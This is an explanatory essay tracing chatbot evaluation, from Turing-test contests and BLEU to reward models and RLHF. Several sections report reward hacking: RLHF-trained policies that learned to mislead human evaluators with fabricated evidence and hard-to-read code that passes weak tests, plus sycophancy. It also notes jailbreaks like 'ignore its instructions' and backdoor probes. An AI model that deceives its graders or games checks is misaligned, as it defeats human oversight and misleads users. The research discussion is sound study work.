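# What decades of chatbot evaluation teach about reward models

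## What do dialogue metrics and reward models try to measure?

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people, either to complete a task such as booking a flight or for open-ended talk. Researchers have built chatbots since the 1960s and have needed ways to judge their quality. A metric is any procedure that turns a reply or a conversation into a score, from counting the words a reply shares with a reference reply to asking a panel of judges. A reward model, a newer development, is a neural network that scores replies by predicting which ones people prefer. Developers use its scores to train another model, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

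Dialogue metrics and reward models are both meant to estimate how a person would judge a piece of text. Over several decades, dialogue researchers discovered what their metrics rewarded by accident, and often measured the effect. Their findings provide a list of faults to look for in reward models.

### Why open-ended talk is hard to score

A flight-booking system can be judged by whether it gets the user the right ticket, but small talk has no such test. Some metrics compare a chatbot's reply with a reference reply that a person wrote for the same occasion. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) gives an example of how this can fail. A user asks, "Have you read Murakami's new novel?" The human reference says no and asks what the book is about. The system says that it has read the book and liked it, though it wasn't its favourite.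 Both replies are fine, but they have almost no words in common. More references would help a little, but nobody can write down every good answer to such a question.

Scoring one reply at a time can also miss problems with the conversation as a whole. For instance, a chatbot's replies might each be sensible even though it never leaves its first topic.

Human evaluation is the obvious remedy, but Cercas Curry and colleagues note that it is subjective, slow and expensive, and takes careful design. Roller, Boureau and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory add in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) that constantly asking for ratings spoils the conversation being tested. They conclude that open-domain conversation has no natural reward. Any score therefore measures a proxy, or stand-in, for the real target.

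### From ELIZA to preference-trained assistants

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT published ELIZA, a program that matched keywords in what the user typed and used them to ask questions like a therapist's. In 1972, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby introduced PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient, and had psychiatrists try to tell its interviews from those of real patients. From 1991, the Loebner Prize turned such tests into a regular contest in which judges ranked programs by how human they seemed.

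Around 2015, researchers turned to neural networks that learned to reply from large collections of recorded exchanges. To score them with little effort, they borrowed metrics from neighbouring fields, mainly BLEU, a translation metric that counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reference reply. Next came learned metrics, which are models that predict the quality of a reply. An early one, ADEM, learned in 2017 from human ratings of replies on Twitter.

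Work on summaries brought the move from using human judgements to evaluate text to using them to train models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) started from a problem familiar to dialogue researchers, that word overlap with a reference is only a rough proxy for quality. The OpenAI team collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and then trained a summariser to score well on that reward model. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter summariser to the human-written reference 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

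This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI soon used it to train models to follow general instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success.

### How a reward model learns from choices

A person reads a prompt and two replies, A and B, and picks the better reply. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, then give a language model a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for any prompt and reply.

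Choices are not numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 50%. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of people would choose A.

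Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, the training step also moves the two scores closer together.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. (Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human references averaged zero.) The formula also places every reply to a prompt on a single scale. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it predicts that 88% prefer A to C, whatever people would have said. The usual training data record which reply won but not by how much, even where the labellers supplied that information. Lambert reports that Meta used the size of the preference when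 it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

The human choices are noisy. In the summary project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, even after training, detailed instructions and regular feedback. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### How the score trains another model

The model in training goes by the name of policy, because one can see it as a rule for choosing replies. It writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. The standard objective is to maximise

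E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's reply. The term E[r(x, y)] is the average score over many prompts and replies. The symbol π stands for the probabilities the policy gives to all possible replies, and π_ref for those given by a frozen copy of the model from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has drifted from π_ref, and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets how heavily this drift is penalized.

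For a single reply, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. If training has made a reply 20 times more likely and β is 0.1, the reply loses about 0.3 points of reward.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's text close to the reward model's training text. The reward model's scores are unreliable on text far from what it was trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, credits the idea to a 2019 proposal by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who were then training dialogue systems on human feedback.

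The objective has an exact best solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy π* thus takes the starting model's replies and reweights them by score. A reply that scores one point above another gains a factor of e^(1/β) over it. With β at 1, that factor is 2.7. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000. A one-point mistake by the reward model gets exactly the same multiplication as a one-point real difference in quality, which is why the choice of β carries so much weight.

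### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose that ordinary replies that end with a question tend to be better, because attentive speakers ask questions. A metric that counts closing questions will then agree fairly well with human judges. A policy trained on that metric will soon end every reply with a question, whether or not the reply is attentive. Closing questions will then no longer indicate better replies, because the correlation came from replies that nobody had selected for their score.

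In reward modelling, over-optimisation happens when training pushes the policy so far towards the proxy that true quality falls while the score still rises. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can score well on new examples too, if the reward model grades them. Roller and colleagues warned of the same problem in chatbots in 2020, writing that proxy metrics under direct optimisation could become "artificially inflated and gradually decoupled from the true underlying quality of the conversation".

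Older metrics mostly faced weaker optimization pressure than reward models do. A research group might try a few designs and publish the one with the best BLEU score. Reinforcement learning optimizes a chatbot against the reward model's score at every training step, without anyone reading the replies.

### Agreement with human judges

Dialogue researchers usually defend a metric by its correlation with human ratings, a number from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. The two common versions are Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fall on a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order. If people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson is 0.8 because the last score is far off the line through the other four.

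The unit of comparison matters more than the choice between the two. Each point is one reply at the utterance level and a whole chatbot at the system level, where the metric's scores and the human ratings are averaged over all the chatbot's replies. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a metric can rank chatbots correctly while being nearly useless on any single reply. System-level figures also tend to rest on few points. With three chatbots, a metric that scored at random would get the order right one time in six. A good system-level metric is enough for choosing between finished systems, but a reward model has to work on individual replies, because training applies its score to each one.

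For reward models, researchers mostly report pairwise accuracy instead, the share of test pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares reward models on five such benchmarks, and one Bradley–Terry model, Skywork-Reward-8B, ranges from 93.9% on its best to 61.7% on its worst. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark produced it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) points out a further limitation, which is that benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench supply both the good and bad replies, whereas in training the policy writes its own and the optimiser steers it towards whatever scores highest.

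### Where reward models stand in late 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes how developers first teach a model to follow instructions by example, then train it on preferences, and also train it with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Reward models belong mainly to the preference stage. They can also be used without further training in best-of-n selection, where the system writes n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

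The automatic checks work for tasks like booking a flight, but still not for open-ended conversation. For work that no program can check, developers increasingly use a large language model as the judge. Such a judge, or generative reward model, writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. It often uses a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the prompt. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to essay feedback, computes the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a reply that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 out of 10. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes the drawback that the reward now depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

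Cost also favors AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but repeat the same biases throughout the data.

Developers have not settled on one design. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a mixture of three methods. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Reward models that output a bare score are efficient and steady, but a policy can more easily exploit them through superficial patterns. Generative judges resist that better but give noisier scores. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced its bare-score reward model with a generative one guided by rubrics, and got robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations.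 In this design, the same network writes the replies and grades them. Lambert, however, finds that generative judges still tend to trail conventional reward models on the standard benchmarks.

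## What kind of chatbot did Turing-test contests reward?

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Evaluators can use the game to score a chatbot on a whole conversation without reference replies. But a chatbot can seem human without conversing well, and contestants found easy ways to seem human.

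### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York maker of theatre equipment, funded the Loebner Prize. The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the event, where Shieber was a referee.

The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so they made it easier. Each conversation had a single topic, which the contestant chose. Judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited ten judges from the general public through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special expertise in computing. Each judge was supposed to spend about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four human confederates. But the rented computers failed, and after almost two hours of repairs, the contest went ahead with two confederates and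 about seven minutes per conversation.

Each judge ranked all eight contestants from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The average rank decided the $1,500 prize, and the line was only for information.

On average, both confederates ranked above every program, but some judges drew the line between humans and programs in the wrong place. Five of the ten judges put Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", on the human side. Two did the same with a program about relationship troubles by Kenneth Colby, the creator of PARRY, and one did with a simulated seven-year-old. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

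Weintraub's program was simple and relied on ELIZA's tricks, such as repeating the judge's sentences with the pronouns swapped. One judge mentioned the weather, said he was ready for some fun and asked for a joke. The program replied with a stock line about the weather and asked why he needed to tell it he was ready for fun.

### PARRY's finesse

Shieber pointed out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. Ignoring a question or making no sense fit that style, and the judge could take any reply that happened to be apt as a sign of a person.

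He called this strategy "PARRY's finesse". The psychiatrists in Colby's experiment did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real paranoid patients. Such patients often ignore questions and change the subject, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms. Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, mocked the result by announcing a simulated patient that never responded and so needed only a typewriter, not a computer.

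The strategy works because a nonsensical reply is evidence of a machine only to the extent that machines talk nonsense more often than people do. Suppose a program talks nonsense in half of its replies and an ordinary person in one of fifty. Each nonsensical reply then multiplies the odds that the judge is talking to a machine by 25. If the judge expects a whimsical person, who talks nonsense a third of the time, the factor drops to 1.5, and it takes eight nonsensical replies to provide about as much evidence as one did before. In the exchanges that Shieber quotes, the program took a minute or more to answer, so a seven-minute conversation would hardly have had room for eight.

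The rules also barred the judges' best methods of detecting a program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would tell that his own program was not a person. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it. That counted as trickery, as did his second idea, repeating the same question several times.

The best-known later chatbot to use this strategy was Eugene Goostman, which three programmers began developing in St Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge. At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, a third of the 30 judges took it for human after five-minute conversations, and the organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered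 between two and four, maybe three, and added that it still didn't know his speciality. That answer would have given it away if it had posed as an adult native speaker.

Warwick's pass mark came from Turing's prediction that by 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, notes that this prediction was not part of the test's criterion. By Warwick's standard, Weintraub's program had already passed in 1991.

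### Shieber's case against the contest

Shieber blamed some of the 1991 mistakes on the scoring. The organisers had told the judges that at least two contestants were human, and after the equipment failed there were exactly two. A judge who mistook a real person for a machine therefore had to label a machine as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases. He also counted two judges who took a confederate for a machine, where Shieber counted three. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people. Shieber answered that two forced errors were his point, and that PARRY's finesse explained the rankings. Epstein was right that having to draw the line between humans and machines could not have produced those rankings, so the judges really were fooled.

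Shieber's larger complaint was that fooling the judges served no clear purpose. He compared the contest with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, established in 1959 and won in 1977. He argued that the Kremer prize worked because it had a clear purpose and a task just beyond existing technology. The Loebner Prize had neither. Turing's argument depended on conversation about any topic, so a test restricted to one topic didn't support any conclusion about intelligence. The unrestricted test was so difficult that nobody could make visible progress on it in a year.

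He imagined a flying contest in 1492 with an annual prize for the highest flight. Someone with springs on his shoes wins the first year, and because there is no time to invent the wing before the next contest, everyone builds bigger springs. Weintraub won the second Loebner contest, in December 1992, with the same strategy he had used in the first, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, suggested that the contest might at least teach something about social psychology. Shieber replied that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. But Dennett had a point, since the contest's most lasting findings are about the judges.

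A contestant soon tested Shieber's criticism. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1996) gave himself one month to build a program that could beat rivals who had worked on theirs for years, to show how futile the contest was. He began with the transcripts of earlier contests. One entrant had made his program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions. Thomas Whalen, the 1994 winner, had given his program the persona of a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so knew nothing of books or prime-time television. Hutchens also noted that a human confederate had won the title of most human in 1994 by being irritable and rude.

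He concluded from the transcripts that word-for-word repetition was the biggest giveaway and that longer replies seemed more human. His program, HeX, which won the 1996 contest, looked first for a stock answer, then checked for common trick questions, for which it had witty replies. If neither worked, it generated semi-random text around the judge's keywords. If that failed too, it turned the judge's sentence into a non sequitur.

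Stricter judging could lower every program's score and still leave evasion as the winning strategy. In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic restriction and chose judges who all worked in or around the computer industry. The programs did considerably worse, according to Hutchens, but the contest still had to name a winner, and Weintraub won again. Whalen attributed his own loss to his refusal to use non sequiturs.

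Amazon faced the same problem when it ran the Alexa Prize, a university competition for chatbots that could hold a social conversation. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gave three reasons for not using a Turing test. First, a machine with access to vast knowledge has no reason to answer as a person would, and may be enjoyable to talk to without doing so. Second, a test of plausibility encourages safe, uninformative replies. Third, a judge who is trying to expose a machine is not paying attention to whether the conversation is enjoyable. The Shakespeare expert of 1991, who lost votes because she knew her subject, illustrates the first objection.

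### Persona prompts

Large language models can pass the Turing test, but how often they pass still depends on the character they play. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run a series of experiments. The first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), found that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, against 66% for human participants. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a more controlled version, where each participant talked to either a person or a machine, and reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

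Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's harder format, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side and has to decide which is the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers from Prolific, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some a persona prompt describing a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and does not pretend to know much about the world.

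The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
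| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona raised the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human from 36% to 73%. It resembles a milder version of Goostman's, since a laconic teenager can be vague or ignorant without arousing suspicion. Jones and Bergen chose it because it had performed best of five prompts in an earlier trial.

In "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test," Jones and Bergen concede that style partly explains the results, but argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain them because the machine had to seem more human than a real person to win a game. That argument is fairly weak, because three judges in 1991 also ranked Weintraub's program above a real person. A better reason to credit the model is that, with the same prompt, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in 73% of games and Llama in only 56%.

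The interrogators' habits had not changed much since 1991. They most often cited linguistic style to explain their verdicts, and only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The most accurate interrogators used the sort of questioning that the 1991 rules had banned. They said something bizarre to see what would happen, or tried standard jailbreaks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions.

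Other experiments broadly agree. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. When players were talking to a machine, they recognised it only 60% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, a Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) let GPT-5.2 write its own persona prompt and set no time limit. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. This sample is too small to rule out a fair ability to spot the machine. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

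Automated judges have a similar weakness. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party experiment and asked which conversation was with the human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59.0% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6%, and the original human interrogators from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable the wording is, stayed about as accurate when the machine had a persona but identified ELIZA only 59% of the time. A short description of a character can thus badly mislead the kind of judge that also supplies rewards in training, although telling humans from machines is a different task from grading an answer.

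### When the judges' verdicts become the reward

People who compare replies for a reward model may be in the same position as the contest judges, although nobody asks them which reply sounds human. A person with a few minutes and no good way to check an answer has to judge it by how it sounds, and a reward model trained on such judgments may learn to score answers the same way.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a policy on a reward of this kind. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot replies and one trained on judgments of answers to this kind of question. They rewarded programs for passing the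 two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked code with about two simple tests.

The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with access to the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

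| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' approval but barely changed correctness. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. Inspecting unreadable code, like inspecting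 whimsical conversation, reveals little about whether anything is wrong.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

A later check of the code undermined half of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly. When they reran the original set-up, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

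Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the full passages accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the original decline also depended on other details of the set-up. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human study, so it is not known how persuasive the repaired policy's remaining errors are.

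*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team said it had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. Much human labelling is done under that time pressure. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and, according to the critics, never mentioned the missing passages. The question-answering results are best read as showing what happens when the grader cannot check the answer.

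The programming results are more reliable. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Tactics and training

Weintraub chose whimsy because he understood the rules. Goostman's programmers gave it the persona of a 13-year-old boy, and Jones and Bergen told their models to deceive and gave them a persona to use. In each case, a person had the idea of misleading the judge. The policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment were not instructed to mislead. Training made high-scoring outputs more likely, and some of those were misleading, which can happen without the developer or the model intending to deceive.

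The original team and its critics disagree about how natural the experiment was, but both accept the general danger. The critics note that it has already appeared in deployed systems trained on users' approval, where one result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

The difference in origin affects how one might catch the problem. Shieber could ask Weintraub how to expose his program, whereas the developer of a trained policy may not know that there is a trick to look for. Tools built to catch deliberate deception may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Earlier researchers had used this kind of probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger was present. Given one flawed and one sound output from that model, the probe identified the flawed one 99.3% of the time. On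 the policy trained by RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

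## Why did word overlap and perplexity fail to pick out good chatbots?

A contest such as the Loebner Prize needs a panel of judges for every program it ranks. Researchers who trained neural chatbots in the 2010s had many versions to compare, so they wanted a score they could compute automatically. They mostly used word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, or perplexity, which measures how well the chatbot predicts what people said.

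### How BLEU scores a reply

BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, dates from 2002. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The n-gram precision, p_n, is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts no more often than the reference contains it. BLEU-N averages the precisions for all lengths up to N and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

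BLEU-N = BP · exp((1/N) Σ log p_n), where BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the reply and r the length of the reference. The usual version is BLEU-4.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how word overlap fails in conversation. John suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The answer is good, but it shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

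Suppose another chatbot answers, "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." This makes little sense, but 8 of its 9 words and 6 of its 8 word pairs match the reference. It is also as long as the reference, so it gets no brevity penalty, and its BLEU-2 is √(8/9 × 6/8), or 0.82. The penalty only lowers the scores of replies shorter than the reference. For example, the one-word reply "Nah" has perfect word precision, but the penalty of exp(1 − 9) cuts its BLEU-1 to 0.0003.

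### Testing the metrics against people

By 2016 many dialogue papers reported BLEU, although hardly anyone had checked whether it matched human opinion of replies in conversation. Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help one another with technical problems. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one picked at random, three from different chatbots and one that a person wrote for the study. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest.

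The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word stems) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

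The last row shows that people agreed closely on which responses were appropriate, so differences in taste can't explain why the metrics failed to match their judgments. On Ubuntu, no metric's correlation with human judgments was distinguishable from zero.

BLEU-4 hardly worked as a measurement, since only four replies scored above a billionth. Its correlation with human ratings on Twitter came from a smoothing constant that gives slight credit for shorter matches. BLEU was also sensitive to length in a way that people were not. Twitter replies within about six words of the reference's length averaged 0.17 on BLEU-1, compared with 0.10 for the other replies. The average human ratings for the two groups were 2.66 and 2.57.

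Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Metrics based on them can give a reply a high score even when its words differ from those in the reference, but they make mistakes of their own. In one Twitter exchange, someone says they have never felt so sad and thanks a friend for caring. The chatbot replies that it is "just so happy for you". The vector metrics scored this reply highly, probably because "happy" lies close to "welcome", which was in the reference.

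Narrow margins of error could make these metrics look convincing, but a narrow margin only means that the metric would give similar scores again. On Ubuntu, the average of word vectors gave the best retrieval system 0.650 and two simpler ones 0.571 and 0.536, each with a margin of error of 0.003. A researcher who saw only those figures would have concluded that the metric was detecting real differences in quality.

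Even the 0.36 for BLEU-2 was too high. In a follow-up, *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues noticed that every tweet in the earlier data began with a speaker marker, left over from preparing the text for one of the chatbots, and that BLEU had counted these markers as matches. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.065, which is indistinguishable from zero on 100 replies. The team also had people rate 4,104 Twitter replies to train its learned metric, ADEM, and BLEU-2's correlation on that set was 0.039.

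Averaging over many replies did not make BLEU reliable either. Lowe and colleagues compared replies from four sources, three chatbots and one human. At the system level, BLEU-2 had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings and BLEU-4 had −0.54, though four points are too few for either correlation to mean much. For translation, BLEU's inventors had reported a correlation of 0.99 over five systems.

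### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no matching words. A neural chatbot gives a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can take a real human reply, w_1 to w_m, and look up the probability p(w_i) that the chatbot gave to each word in turn. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(w_i))

If a chatbot assigns the three words of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. The chatbot is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1.

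Perplexity partly solves the problem of John's movie. A good chatbot can spread its probability over many sensible replies, and it gets credit for giving the actual reply a reasonable probability even if it would have said something else. Neural chatbots already learn to minimise perplexity in ordinary training, so measuring it takes no extra computation. But it can't be used for systems that choose from stored replies without giving word probabilities. It is also computed only on human text, so it doesn't evaluate anything the chatbot itself writes.

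### ConvAI2

The second Conversational Intelligence Challenge, ConvAI2, tested perplexity and two other automatic metrics on chatbots that people also judged. The organisers announced the result at NeurIPS in December 2018. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) omits the minus sign and the exponential from the perplexity formula, which leaves an average log-probability. That can never be above zero, so the positive perplexity scores in the report must come from the full formula.

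The task was to get to know a stranger. Pairs of online workers each received a persona of about five sentences, such as "I am an artist" and "I recently got a cat", and chatted in character. Entrants trained their chatbots on these conversations, and the organisers kept 1,015 new conversations for testing.

Besides perplexity, the organisers used F1 and hits@1. F1 measures word overlap and ignores word order. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the chatbot's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the chatbot's reply. For hits@1, the model has to pick the real reply from a list that also contains 19 replies from other conversations.

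Twenty-three teams entered, and Hugging Face won on all three metrics. The top seven teams qualified for the human round, and one withdrew. Online workers then had 100 conversations of four to six turns with each remaining system and rated their enjoyment of each conversation from 1 to 4.

| System | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1% | 17.8 | 3.11 |
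| Hugging Face | 16.3 | 80.7% | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8% | – | 2.44 |
| Organisers' retrieval baseline | – | 55.2% | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.9 | 13.8% | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |

Human judges gave real people a score of 3.48. Lost in Conversation won the grand prize after placing sixth on the automatic leaderboard. ADAPT Centre was second on that leaderboard, but the judges ranked it last. They rated it well below the organisers' own baseline, even though that baseline had the lowest F1 in the table.

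Perplexity did better in the contest than its reputation suggests. It ranked the four finalists that had perplexity scores in the same order as people did, except that it swapped Mohd Shadab Alam and Happy Minions, which were almost level. Lost in Conversation had no perplexity score, so the two best chatbots couldn't be compared on it. Four systems are too few to settle much, and Dinan and colleagues say that they had too little data to study the correlations in depth.

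F1 did much worse. The organisers found that a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words from the training data, would score 19.6, just above Hugging Face's 19.5. Suppose someone asks what you do for fun, and the reference is "i like to paint and do yoga". Five of the nonsense reply's nine words match five of the reference's seven, which gives an F1 of 62.5 out of 100. A sensible reply, "Mostly hiking with my dogs", scores 0. The nonsense scores well because a few very common words turn up in nearly every reference, while the words that carry the meaning of a good reply rarely match.

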